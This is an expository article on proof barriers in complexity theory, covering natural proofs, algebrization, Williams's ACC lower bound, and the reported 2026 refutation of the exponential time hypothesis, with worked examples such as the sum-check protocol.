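For example, suppose G has hardness 2^(k^(1/3)) and Φ gives an attack of size 2^(5n). With a key of k = n^4 bits, the generator should resist circuits of size up to 2^(n^(4/3)). This exceeds 2^(5n) when n > 125, so the attack contradicts the hardness of G.

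### How strong the assumption is

The barrier is conditional on the assumption that some generator with an n-bit seed has hardness 2^(n^ε), where ε can be any positive constant, even 1/100. The traditional evidence for this is that the best known algorithms for factoring and the discrete logarithm problem (finding x given g, a prime p, and g^x modulo p) take time roughly 2^(n^(1/3)).

Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built pseudorandom functions in TC0 whose security depends on these two problems, so the barrier probably already applies to TC0. This matches fairly well where progress stopped. Constant-depth circuits that count modulo 6 lie between the circuits covered by the 1987 results and TC0. Cryptographers have no candidate pseudorandom functions for those circuits, and Ryan Williams proved a lower bound against them in 2010.

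The link between lower bounds and attacks also appears in circuit classes where lower bounds have been proved. One such class is AC0[2], which consists of constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*, point out that the Razborov–Smolensky method distinguishes any function in AC0[2] from a random one. It needs only quasipolynomially many samples (2 to some power of log n). This is good evidence that Razborov and Rudich's definition captures a real feature of the methods.

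Razborov and Rudich proved, without any assumption, that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm requires circuits of size 2^(n^ε), for any ε > 0. If the problem is easy, the lower bound is false. If it is hard, it is also hard on average, so it yields a strong pseudorandom generator, which a natural property would break. Aaronson explains that, roughly, a natural proof that the problem takes time t(n) would also show that it takes at most 2^(t^(−1)(n)), where t^(−1) is the inverse of t. With t(n) = 2^(√n) and n equal to a million, the problem would need at least 2^1000 steps and at most about 2^397, which is a contradiction. Natural proofs therefore can't prove lower bounds beyond "half-exponential" functions, for which t(t(n)) grows roughly exponentially.

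Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, remove the assumption in another setting by considering only natural properties that AC0 circuits can test. These include the property Φ from the parity proof and the properties behind most other known bounds for constant-depth circuits. They constructed pseudorandom functions that have depth-d circuits of size 2^(n^(O(1/d))) and look random to every such test.

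Therefore, no proof of this kind gives a lower bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))) for circuits of depth d. For depth 20, this limit is 2^(n^(7/15)), well above the bound of about 2^(n^(1/19)) that the Switching Lemma gives. The security of the new functions also depends on the Switching Lemma, so the main tool for constant-depth circuits has been used to prove a result that limits how far it can improve on its existing bounds.

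For general circuits, the barrier is less informative about where research is stuck. The best lower bound for an explicit function is about 5n gates. In a comment on Lipton's post, the mathematician Timothy Chow calculated which polynomial lower bounds the Razborov–Rudich argument excludes. If circuits of size n^c can compute generators of hardness 2^(n^ε), there are no natural proofs of lower bounds n^e with e > 1 + c/ε. For c = 2 and ε = 1/3, that means e > 7. The calculation doesn't rule out a natural proof of an n^6 lower bound, which would be an enormous advance.

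### Proofs that are not natural

Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier because it lacks largeness. A diagonal problem is hard because it is built to differ from every program on a list, and a random function isn't built that way. But the relativization barrier still applies to diagonalization, so a proof that P ≠ NP has to avoid both barriers.

Shannon's counting argument avoids constructivity instead. The property of needing more than n^(log n) gates is large and useful, but under the cryptographic assumption no fast algorithm can test for it, or for any large part of it. However, counting does not identify a particular hard function. Lower bounds for monotone circuits fall outside the definition because nobody has a workable notion of a random monotone function.

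Lipton suggested a way to use monotone circuits against general ones. Given a function f of n bits, define a function L(f) of n pairs of bits:

- If some pair is (1, 1), the output is 1.
- If no pair is (1, 1) but some pair is (0, 0), the output is 0.
- Otherwise each pair holds a bit and its negation, and the output is f applied to the first bits.

L(f) is always monotone, and its smallest monotone circuit has at most 4n more gates than the smallest circuit for f that has negations only at its inputs. A strong enough monotone lower bound for L(f) would therefore give a general lower bound for f. Lipton asked whether the barrier applies, since L(f) is very unlike a random function and outputs 1 on all but a (3/4)^n fraction of its inputs.

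The natural proofs barrier can apply, because any test on L(f) is also a test on f. We can compute the truth table of L(f) from that of f in time 2^(O(n)), so if the test is fast and succeeds for many functions f, it gives a natural property. Lipton's transformation helps only when combined with a monotone argument that works for rare functions, and the known monotone arguments don't work for functions of the form L(f). Chow replied that there is no definite barrier here, but that no one has an idea of how to proceed.

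Lipton complained more broadly that researchers let impossibility results frighten them away from problems. Sanjeev Arora had made a similar point in a draft of the textbook *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007). Arora and others had almost stopped working on circuit lower bounds because Razborov and Rudich's result discouraged them, and Arora came to see this as an overreaction. Arora expected a lower-bound proof for Clique to apply to random functions too, and proposed giving up constructivity.

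Arora's example comes from graph coloring. Finding how many colors a graph needs is NP-hard in general, but László Lovász used a theorem from topology to find the exact number for a symmetrical family called Kneser graphs. So a property can be hard to test in general and still be provable in a case with enough structure.

Williams showed in 2013 that constructivity is harder to avoid than this suggests. For the usual circuit classes, NEXP lies outside the class exactly when some constructive property is useful against it. The property has to hold for at least one function at infinitely many input lengths, but it doesn't have to be large. Any proof of such a lower bound therefore implies that a fast test exists, even if the proof never mentions one. This doesn't refute Arora, since someone could prove the bound without knowing the test, but it does suggest that largeness is the better condition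 to give up.

Chow's *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that, under Razborov and Rudich's own assumption, there is a simple property that is easy to test, useful against P/poly, held by some function in NP, and only slightly too rare to satisfy largeness. A fraction of about 2^(−q(n)) of all functions have it, where q grows slightly faster than any polynomial, whereas largeness requires 2^(−O(n)). By comparison, a property that only one function has would have density 2^(−2^n). But Chow's proof assumes that strong generators exist, which already implies P ≠ NP, so it doesn't offer a way to prove the separation unconditionally.

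If small circuits can decide 3SAT, then small circuits can also find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. Brynmor Chapman and Williams proposed in 2014 to use this property of NP-complete problems, so that a lower-bound proof need only rule out circuits that output such an assignment as evidence. They proved that if NP is not contained in P/poly, a proof of this kind exists and comes with a fast test that accepts many functions. The original barrier doesn't apply to such a proof, because the test may also accept functions that have small circuits, as long as those circuits don't output evidence for their answers.

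### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

A barrier that depends on a hardness conjecture loses its support if a new algorithm refutes the conjecture. In October 2026, a prominent conjecture of this type, the exponential time hypothesis, turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Complexity theorists had based hundreds of other lower bounds on this hypothesis.

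OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on October 26 with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, and Anthropic soon released its own proof. For every fixed k, the new algorithms solve k-SAT, the version of 3SAT with up to k variables per clause, in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). They also count the satisfying assignments, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Simpler proofs followed within weeks. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

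The new exponent is smaller than cn for every constant c, but only once n is enormous. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is about 0.66n when n = 2^100, whereas n^0.9 is less than n/1,000. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type give no gain for general 3SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Nobody can use the algorithms in practice at these sizes, but that doesn't protect the barrier, which concerns growth as n increases without limit.

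The assumption survives because the new running time is still far above 2^(n^ε). To attack a generator with a 3SAT algorithm, we write the question of whether a given string is one of its possible outputs as a formula, with roughly one variable for each gate of the generator. If a generator with a k-bit seed has k^2 gates, the formula has about k^2 variables, and the new algorithm is far slower than trying all 2^k seeds. Even for a generator with only a linear number of gates, the exponent in the running time would be k^(1−o(1)), which is k divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of k. Razborov and Rudich need the exponent to be at least k^ε for some positive ε.

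To refute their assumption, a 3SAT algorithm would have to run in time 2^(n^(o(1))), where the exponent is eventually smaller than every fixed power of n. Replacing k by any polynomial in k, such as k^2, would then make no difference, and the algorithm would break every generator. Fortnow gives the same threshold when explaining why the new method doesn't help with problems such as Traveling Salesman. Translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables, so subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))).

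These two speeds are far apart. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that 3SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. An algorithm with running time 2^(√n) would refute this conjecture too, but the natural proofs barrier could still hold. The conjecture also doesn't directly support the barrier, because 3SAT could be hard on some inputs even if no strong pseudorandom generators exist.

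Attacks on particular cryptographic problems test the assumption more directly. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson reports that an Anthropic AI found a quasipolynomial quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two lattice problems that underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Quasipolynomial time is well below 2^(n^ε), so the barrier would be removed if Boolean circuits could break every generator that fast. But this is a quantum attack on two structured problems, and the assumption concerns Boolean circuits. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms doesn't remove the barrier for the same reason.

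Days earlier, in *Every call* (2026), Aaronson wrote that it would take astonishing luck for all current cryptographic protocols to survive AI mathematicians. That seems right, but the barrier could still hold if most of them were broken. It requires only one generator of hardness 2^(n^ε), which could be one that nobody uses or has even thought of.

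## Algebrization: why adding polynomials to the old methods is not enough

In December 1989, complexity theorists completed a proof of IP = PSPACE that fails with some oracles. The theorem means that whenever the answer to a PSPACE problem is yes, an untrusted prover can convince a randomized polynomial-time verifier of it. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of university course notes, the last steps took about four weeks. Noam Nisan had a protocol with several provers on November 27. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a single-prover protocol for counting problems on December 13, and Adi Shamir extended it to PSPACE on December 26.

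Arithmetization turns logical formulas into polynomials. Combined with diagonalization, it avoids both the relativization and natural proofs barriers, which raised the question of whether the combination could settle P versus NP. In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson proved in *Algebrization* that it cannot.

### Arithmetization and the sum-check protocol

Arithmetization turns a logical formula into a polynomial so that one can evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. If the polynomials F and G stand for two formulas, then F·G stands for "both are true", 1 − F for "the first is false", and F + G − F·G for "at least one is true". So "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. This polynomial gives the same answers as the formula on 0/1 inputs, but it can also be evaluated at x = 5, y = 3, where it equals −7.

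The extra values make false claims easy to catch. Two formulas can differ on just one of 2^n assignments, and testing random assignments would almost certainly miss the difference. But two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so testing a random point almost always reveals the difference.

The sum-check protocol uses this to count satisfying assignments. Adding up x + y − xy over the four 0/1 inputs gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of assignments that satisfy "x or y". A prover can convince a verifier of this total as follows:

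1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result as a polynomial in x. Here it is x + (x + 1 − x), which simplifies to x + 1.
2. The verifier evaluates x + 1 at 0 and 1 and checks that 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 6. The true sum is (5 + 0 − 0) + (5 + 1 − 5), which is also 6.
4. With many variables the verifier could not compute that sum unaided, so the prover has to justify the 6 in the same way. The prover sends 5 − 4y, and the verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6.
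5. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and the prover's polynomial gives −7. No variables remain, so the verifier evaluates x + y − xy at (5, 3) and gets −7 as well.

A prover who claims the total is 4 must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. This polynomial equals the true one, x + 1, only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover has to defend another false total in the next round, and the verifier catches the lie in the last check.

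The actual protocol does all arithmetic modulo a large prime q. A 3SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a polynomial of degree at most 1,200, so a cheating prover gets lucky in any one round with probability at most 1,200/q. The number of satisfying assignments can be as high as 2^100, so q must be larger than that. Over 100 rounds, the total risk is then below 1 in 10^25, and the verifier does not have to check all 2^100 assignments.

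To show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover shows that the total is 0. Shamir also translated "for every" and "there is" into operations on polynomials. Each operation can double the degree, so the protocol has extra steps to lower it, for instance by replacing x^2 with x, which has the same values at 0 and 1.

The final check requires the formula itself. If the formula contains a call to an oracle A, the verifier needs a value for that call at a point like (5, 3), but the oracle answers only questions about strings of 0s and 1s. Some low-degree polynomial matches A on those strings, but its value elsewhere can depend on all 2^n of A's answers, too many for the verifier to collect.

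In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Sipser and Fortnow had already constructed an oracle for which no protocol avoids this difficulty.

### Circuit lower bounds that avoid both older barriers

Arithmetization also led to new circuit lower bounds. MA is a version of NP in which the program that checks the certificate may use random choices and has a small chance of error. MA_EXP is the same with exponential time. Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf proved in 1998 that some problem in MA_EXP has no polynomial-size circuits:

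1. Suppose that every problem in MA_EXP has polynomial-size circuits. Then so does the prover's task in the sum-check protocol, which is a counting problem.
2. The verifier now needs no conversation. The certificate can be a circuit that plays the prover, and the verifier can question the circuit. If the circuit is wrong, the sum-check protocol catches it. So counting problems are in MA.
3. By Toda's theorem, the whole polynomial hierarchy is then in MA. Allowing exponential time on both sides puts NEXP^NP inside MA_EXP.
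4. By Kannan's theorem, some problem in NEXP^NP has no polynomial-size circuits, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof does not relativize, because step 2 uses arithmetization. It isn't natural either, because Kannan's theorem is proved by diagonalization. N. V. Vinodchandran and Rahul Santhanam then used similar arguments for smaller classes. Santhanam showed that for every k, circuits of size n^k cannot solve every problem in PromiseMA, a variant of MA whose programs only have to behave properly on some inputs.

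### Giving one side the polynomial

Aaronson and Wigderson wanted a class of techniques that includes all of these proofs. They proposed giving the verifier the value it lacks in the last step of the sum-check protocol. A low-degree extension Ã of an oracle A is a polynomial that agrees with A on all 0/1 inputs and whose degree in each variable is below a fixed constant. If A answers "yes" to 01, 10 and 11 and "no" to 00, one extension is x + y − xy. A machine with oracle Ã can also query the polynomial at other points, such as (5, 3).

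They define algebrizing separately for two kinds of statement:

- "C is contained in D" algebrizes if C^A is contained in D^Ã for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã.
- "C is not contained in D" algebrizes if C^Ã is not contained in D^A for every A and Ã.

So one class gets only the oracle, while the other also gets the oracle's extension. The extension always goes to the class whose extra power helps make the statement true, which guarantees that every relativizing result also algebrizes.

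IP = PSPACE algebrizes because the prover and verifier can follow the usual protocol, with the verifier querying Ã whenever the last check needs the value of an oracle call at a non-Boolean point. The lower bounds for MA_EXP and PromiseMA algebrize too, since the interactive proof is their only non-relativizing ingredient. So does MIP = NEXP, the counterpart of IP = PSPACE for several provers, as long as the NEXP machines make only polynomial-length queries.

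Aaronson and Wigderson then constructed oracles which show that no algebrizing result can establish any of the following:

- P ≠ NP or P = NP.
- NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized polynomial-time programs solve with a small chance of error.
- Randomized polynomial-time programs that err only on yes-cases can do without their randomness.
- NEXP is not contained in P/poly.
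- Some problem in NP needs more than linear-size circuits.

The case of P ≠ NP can reuse Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracle, a PSPACE-complete set A relative to which P = NP. The multilinear extension Ã of A, which has degree at most 1 in each variable, is a sum of 2^n terms. A program can add these one at a time while reusing its memory, so Ã can be computed in PSPACE, and NP^Ã = P^A = PSPACE.

For P = NP, the oracle again hides a string that a program has to find, but the program can now also query points outside the 0/1 inputs. It might query 8,000 points of a polynomial in 20 variables and get 0 each time. Requiring a multilinear polynomial to be 0 at a point puts one linear equation on its 2^20 coefficients. By linear algebra, some multilinear polynomial is 0 at all the queried points and 1 on at least 1,040,576 of the 0/1 strings. If w is any of these strings, we can multiply this polynomial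 by the one that is 1 at w and 0 at every other 0/1 string. The product is an extension of the set that contains only w, and it is 0 at every queried point, so w could still be the hidden string. The program has therefore ruled out at most 8,000 strings, which it could also have done with 8,000 queries to the ordinary oracle.

This product has degree 2 in each variable, and the argument would fail with degree 1. Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka noticed that the value of a multilinear extension at (1/2, ..., 1/2), multiplied by 2^n, is the number of strings in the set, so a single query can replace the entire sum-check protocol. For example, x + y − xy equals 3/4 at (1/2, 1/2), and multiplying by 4 gives 3 strings.

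### A separation through communication complexity

Aaronson and Wigderson's other method for building oracles does work with multilinear extensions. It draws on communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each has only half the data. Alice has the oracle's answers on strings that start with 0, and Bob has its answers on strings that start with 1. Together they can simulate any program that queries Ã, because each value of a multilinear extension is a weighted sum of the values of A.

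To evaluate x + y − xy at (5, 3), Alice adds up the terms with x = 0 and gets −12, while Bob adds up the terms with x = 1 and gets 5. Alice sends Bob her −12, and he adds it to his 5 to get −7. If a program makes T queries over a field with q elements, Alice and Bob can get its result by exchanging on the order of T·n·log q bits.

Deciding whether A contains both 0z and 1z for some string z is an NP problem with oracle A, because z is a certificate that two queries can check. For Alice and Bob it is the Disjointness problem, in which each has a set and they want to know whether the sets overlap. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that even a randomized protocol for this problem must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the input, here 2^(n−1). So a randomized program needs on the order of 2^n/(n log q) queries to Ã, far more than polynomial time allows. A standard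 diagonalization then gives an oracle for which NP^A is not contained in BPP^Ã.

The same translation works for other kinds of program. Alexander Razborov's lower bound for quantum protocols implies that no algebrizing proof can show NP ⊆ BQP. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) used the translation to show that arithmetization alone cannot prove NISZK ⊆ PP. NISZK is a class of problems for which a prover can demonstrate a yes answer in one message while revealing almost nothing else.

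### How much the barrier covers

The barrier closely matches the history of circuit lower bounds. Algebrizing proofs gave superpolynomial bounds for MA_EXP but cannot give them for NEXP, and they gave superlinear bounds for PromiseMA but cannot give them for NP. Under standard hardness assumptions MA equals NP, so PromiseMA and NP may be nearly the same class even though the methods work only for the first.

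Aaronson and Wigderson attribute the limit to arithmetization using so little information about the formula. It converts a short formula into a polynomial, then treats the polynomial as a black box of low degree. The formula's shortness matters only because it lets the verifier evaluate the polynomial. Yet the answers to polynomially many random queries contain enough information to essentially reconstruct a short 3SAT formula, although nobody knows how to do this efficiently. A proof that exploited the structure of short formulas in this way could escape the barrier.

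Two other obvious ways around the barrier do not help with P versus NP. The first is to rewrite the extension as a Boolean function, extend that function, and repeat this any fixed number of times. This can't prove P ≠ NP, because all the extensions of the PSPACE-complete oracle stay in PSPACE. The second is to replace numbers with matrices of polynomial size, which doesn't help either. But repeated extension may still be enough for other questions on the list, including NEXP versus P/poly.

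The usual way to test whether two circuits that add and multiply compute the same polynomial is to compare them at random points. Strong enough lower bounds for such circuits would make the randomness unnecessary. Aaronson pointed out in *Barriers to proving P!=NP and moving this blog* that no algebrizing proof can remove the randomness, so none can prove those lower bounds. He also cautioned that algebrization does not include the natural proofs barrier. For some natural proofs, such as those about constant-depth circuits, it isn't clear what algebrizing would mean.

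### Objections to the definition, and two repairs

Because the definition gives the two classes different oracles, algebrizing results might together imply a result that doesn't algebrize. Suppose someone used algebrizing methods to prove that some class C is contained in NEXP but not in P/poly. Then NEXP would not be contained in P/poly, which is one of the statements that do not algebrize. This can't happen with relativizing results, because both facts would hold for the same oracle. But here one fact concerns C^A and the other concerns C^Ã, so together they imply nothing about either oracle.

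This is a serious gap for NEXP versus P/poly. It matters much less for P ≠ NP, because the PSPACE-complete oracle and its extension are equally powerful, so it makes no difference which class gets the oracle and which gets the extension.

In 2009 Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova closed the gap with axioms in *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization*. They took Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani's axioms for relativizing proofs and added one called Arithmetic Checkability. Under this axiom, every NP problem has a verifier that is an easily computed low-degree polynomial f, so that x is a yes-case exactly when f(x, y) ≠ 0 for some 0/1 string y. Anything that follows from statements provable from these axioms is then also provable from them.

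The new axiom is strong enough to prove IP = PSPACE and the MA_EXP lower bound. A slightly stronger version still does not settle P versus NP or whether BPP equals P. Impagliazzo and colleagues found that it also fails to prove MIP = NEXP when queries can be exponentially long, although arithmetization was central to the original proof. They left open whether the axioms can prove that NEXP is not contained in P/poly, the case where the gap mattered most.

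Barış Aydınlıoğlu and Eric Bach covered that case in 2016 in *Affine Relativization*, which gives both classes the same oracle. This oracle must be the multilinear extension Ã of some set A. They avoid an apparent infinite regress, in which arithmetizing a formula that calls Ã requires an extension of Ã, then an extension of that, and so on. Each value of Ã is a sum over values of A, so they rewrite the formula as a sum over a formula that calls only A, and arithmetizing this one requires only Ã.

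Their definition applies to whole proofs and is closed under inference. The main results that Aaronson and Wigderson had classed as algebrizing have proofs of this kind, while none of the statements about ordinary computers that they had shown not to algebrize do. MIP = NEXP is a partial exception, because the definition covers the step that turns a barely reliable protocol into a reliable one but not an earlier step that relies on the local checkability of computations. Even so, this is the best evidence that the barrier reflects a real limit of arithmetization and not a quirk of the 2008 definition.

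### New barriers from 2025

Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to use communication complexity to build oracles that give large classes small circuits. Chen, Hu and Ren found a way in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025). They start from the observation that proving a circuit lower bound is like finding a string that is missing from a list. The list contains the truth tables of all functions with small circuits, so any truth table not on it belongs to a hard function.

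If Alice and Bob each have half of such a list, they can find a missing string with little communication by binary search, so this version gives no barrier. Chen and colleagues made the problem harder by giving Alice and Bob m strings each and asking them to find a string that is not the bitwise XOR of one of Alice's and one of Bob's. A random guess nearly always works. With strings of 100 bits and m = 2^20, at most 2^40 of the 2^100 possible answers are wrong. But a random guess gives a different answer each time, and a lower bound needs one specific hard function. A randomized protocol that gives the same correct answer in most runs must exchange at least on the order of m/n bits, where n is the length of the strings.

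The oracle A stores both lists. If a machine's truth table is the XOR of Alice's i-th string and Bob's j-th string, a small circuit with i and j built in can compute any entry by looking up one bit of each string in A. So wherever the machine fails to find a missing string, the problem it decides has small circuits.

Chen and colleagues used this method to build an oracle that gives linear-size circuits to every problem in BPE, the class of problems that randomized programs can solve in time 2^(O(n)) with a small chance of error. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar oracle, but its extension had degree 2 in each variable. The new extension is multilinear, so the barrier also covers affinely relativizing proofs.

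The 1998 lower bound for MA_EXP holds at infinitely many input lengths, but may not hold at every length. Another of their oracles shows that extending it to every length, at least for the promise version of the class, will require non-algebrizing methods. They also found evidence that algebrizing proofs cannot raise the bound above half-exponential size, but so far they have shown this only for a subclass that contains the known hard problem.

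Chen and colleagues report that every superpolynomial lower bound they know of for general circuits algebrizes. But the barrier doesn't explain every case where progress has stopped. In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson suggested that ordinary arithmetization might be enough to extend Santhanam's theorem from PromiseMA to MA. Nobody has done this or found an algebrization barrier against it.

The proof of IP = PSPACE came fourteen years after the relativization barrier, and a barrier theorem covering the proof's method came about eighteen years after that. Aaronson and Wigderson could define the wider class of methods because they could see from the sum-check protocol exactly which step fails with an oracle and what would repair it. Researchers in 1975 had no such example. Algebrization was likewise defined without examples of methods that nobody has invented yet, so it may not cover them.

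## Proofs that got past the barriers: ACC circuits in 2010 and VP versus VNP in 2026

In 2010, Ryan Williams showed that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC circuits, a lower bound that avoids the relativization, natural proofs and algebrization barriers all at once. In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. All of these proofs combine diagonalization with other techniques.

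### A slightly faster satisfiability algorithm

ACC circuits are constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MOD m gates for a fixed m, where a MOD m gate outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s among its inputs is divisible by m (Williams, *Algorithms as Lower Bounds*). Although these circuits look weak, little had been proved about their limits before 2010. According to Williams in *ACC Circuit Lower Bounds*, nobody had ruled out that depth-3 circuits made only of MOD 6 gates could solve every problem in EXP^NP, which is exponential time with an oracle for an NP-complete problem.

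Williams began with an algorithm for ACC-SAT, the question of whether some input makes a given ACC circuit output 1. Exhaustive search tries all 2^n inputs. The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n − n^δ) steps, where δ > 0 is a small constant that depends on the depth and on m:

1. Choose k = n^δ of the inputs. Make 2^k copies of the circuit, one for each way of fixing those inputs, and join the copies with an OR gate. The new circuit is much larger, but it has only n − k inputs, and it is satisfiable exactly when the old one is.
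2. Rewrite the new circuit as a polynomial. Andrew Yao, Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui had shown that the output of an ACC circuit depends only on how many ANDs in a certain list are true. Adding up the ANDs gives a polynomial whose value is this count. If k is small enough, the list has far fewer than 2^(n−k) entries.
3. Compute the polynomial at all 2^(n−k) inputs together. For a polynomial in 20 variables, separate evaluations can take 3^20 additions, or about 3.5 billion. A method that handles one variable at a time and reuses partial sums needs about 10 million.
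4. Check whether any of the resulting counts makes the circuit output 1.

*the ryan wiliams combine* (2012), a post on Lipton's blog, states step 3 as a "fast evaluation lemma". By this lemma, one can evaluate an ACC circuit on all 2^n inputs in time 2^n·n^(O(1)), even if the circuit has quasipolynomial size. The average time per input is then polynomial, which is less than the time needed to read a circuit of that size.

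### From the algorithm to a lower bound

Williams used a faster algorithm, which is an upper bound, to prove a lower bound by contradiction. If the lower bound were false, the algorithm would contradict the time hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic machines, which can guess a certificate and then check it. The theorem gives a problem L that these machines can solve in about 2^n steps but not in substantially fewer.

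1. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size ACC circuits.
2. For an input x of n bits, write the machine's run on x as a 3SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when x is a yes-case of L. The formula has slightly more than 2^n clauses, too many to write down in the time we want, but a small circuit can output the ith clause when given i.
3. Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Avi Wigderson had proved that under an assumption like the one in step 1, satisfiable formulas of this kind have satisfying assignments with short descriptions. Here, a polynomial-size ACC circuit W gives the value of the jth variable when its input is j.
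4. A new machine for L can therefore guess W, which takes polynomially many bits instead of 2^n.
5. To check the guess, the machine builds an ACC circuit D that outputs 1 on input i exactly when W violates the ith clause. D has only slightly more than n inputs. W is a satisfying assignment exactly when D is unsatisfiable.
6. The ACC-SAT algorithm decides this in about 2^(n − n^δ) steps. The new machine solves L faster than the hierarchy theorem allows, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

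A small speedup is enough for the proof because the hierarchy theorem separates time bounds that differ only slightly. Beating exhaustive search by a factor growing slightly faster than every polynomial in n would have been enough.

The ACC-SAT algorithm is also the part of the proof that does not relativize. If the circuits had gates for an arbitrary oracle, there would be no reason to expect them to have the kind of polynomial used in step 2 of the algorithm. Aaronson explained in the comments on his blog post *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating* that one can construct an oracle relative to which NEXP has small ACC circuits. This remains true if the NEXP machines also get the oracle's low-degree extension, so the theorem does not algebrize either.

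It is less clear whether Williams's proof got past a natural proofs barrier. The proof ends in a diagonalization, so it has no obvious need for largeness. But without candidate pseudorandom functions for ACC, there may be no such barrier at this level. Aaronson concluded that if there is one, Williams got around it.

The theorem's weakness is that NEXP is so large. The machine in step 4 has to guess W, and deterministic exponential-time machines cannot guess, so the argument fails even for EXP. *Progress on the Frontier* (2018) describes how Cody Murray and Williams later replaced NEXP with NQP, a much smaller class whose nondeterministic machines get only 2^((log n)^(O(1))) steps.

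Only the satisfiability algorithm is specific to ACC. A similar speedup over exhaustive search for constant-depth circuits with majority gates would put some NEXP problem outside TC0, and one for general circuits would put some NEXP problem outside P/poly. The algorithm could also solve an easier problem, which is to distinguish unsatisfiable circuits from circuits that at least a quarter of all inputs satisfy, as long as it is deterministic and beats exhaustive search by more than a polynomial factor. This problem is trivial with randomness, because the probability that 100 random inputs all fail to satisfy a circuit of the second kind is at most (3/4)^100, or about 3 in 10^13.

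### What the k-SAT algorithms of 2026 add

Williams's method converts algorithms into lower bounds, so the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 should also yield a lower bound. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola had worked out the connection years earlier by simplifying the circuit that outputs the ith clause until each output bit depended on only a constant number of bits of i. This implies that if the hypothesis is false, some problem in E^NP (the version of EXP^NP with running time 2^(O(n))) has no linear-size circuits.

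To apply this argument with the 2026 running time, suppose that problems in E^NP have circuits of size s. The circuit D then has on the order of s gates, and writing it as a 3SAT formula takes about one variable per gate. The deterministic algorithm decides the formula in 2^(O(s log log s/√log s)) steps. This running time contradicts the hierarchy theorem if it is well below 2^n, which is true for s up to a small constant times n√log n/log log n. So some problem in E^NP needs circuits of slightly more than linear size.

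The gain over linear size is tiny. Ignoring constants, the extra factor is about 1.5 at n = 2^100 and 7.5 at n = 2^10,000. The method also goes no further, because the new algorithms are slower than exhaustive search on circuits with n^2 gates, just as they are against pseudorandom generators. A proof that NEXP is not contained in P/poly would need an algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the number of inputs, and the refutation of the hypothesis doesn't provide one.

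### Permanents, determinants and algebraic circuits

The other case concerns the permanent and the determinant of a square matrix. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row without using any column twice. The determinant adds up the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2 and the permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

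The determinant is easy to compute because its signs let Gaussian elimination work. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) estimates that a 30×30 determinant takes about 810,000 operations even without division, while a standard formula for a permanent of the same size takes about 970 billion, a number that more than doubles with each added row and column.

There is good reason to expect the permanent to be hard to compute. If a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 otherwise, its permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing such permanents is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

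An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants and combines them by addition and multiplication, reusing intermediate results freely. Fortnow gives the definitions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026):

- VP consists of families of polynomials that have polynomial-size algebraic circuits, polynomially many variables and polynomial degree. The determinant is in VP.
- VNP consists of families of the form f(x) = Σ g(x, e), where g is in VP and the sum runs over all 0/1 strings e of some polynomial length. The permanent is in VNP.

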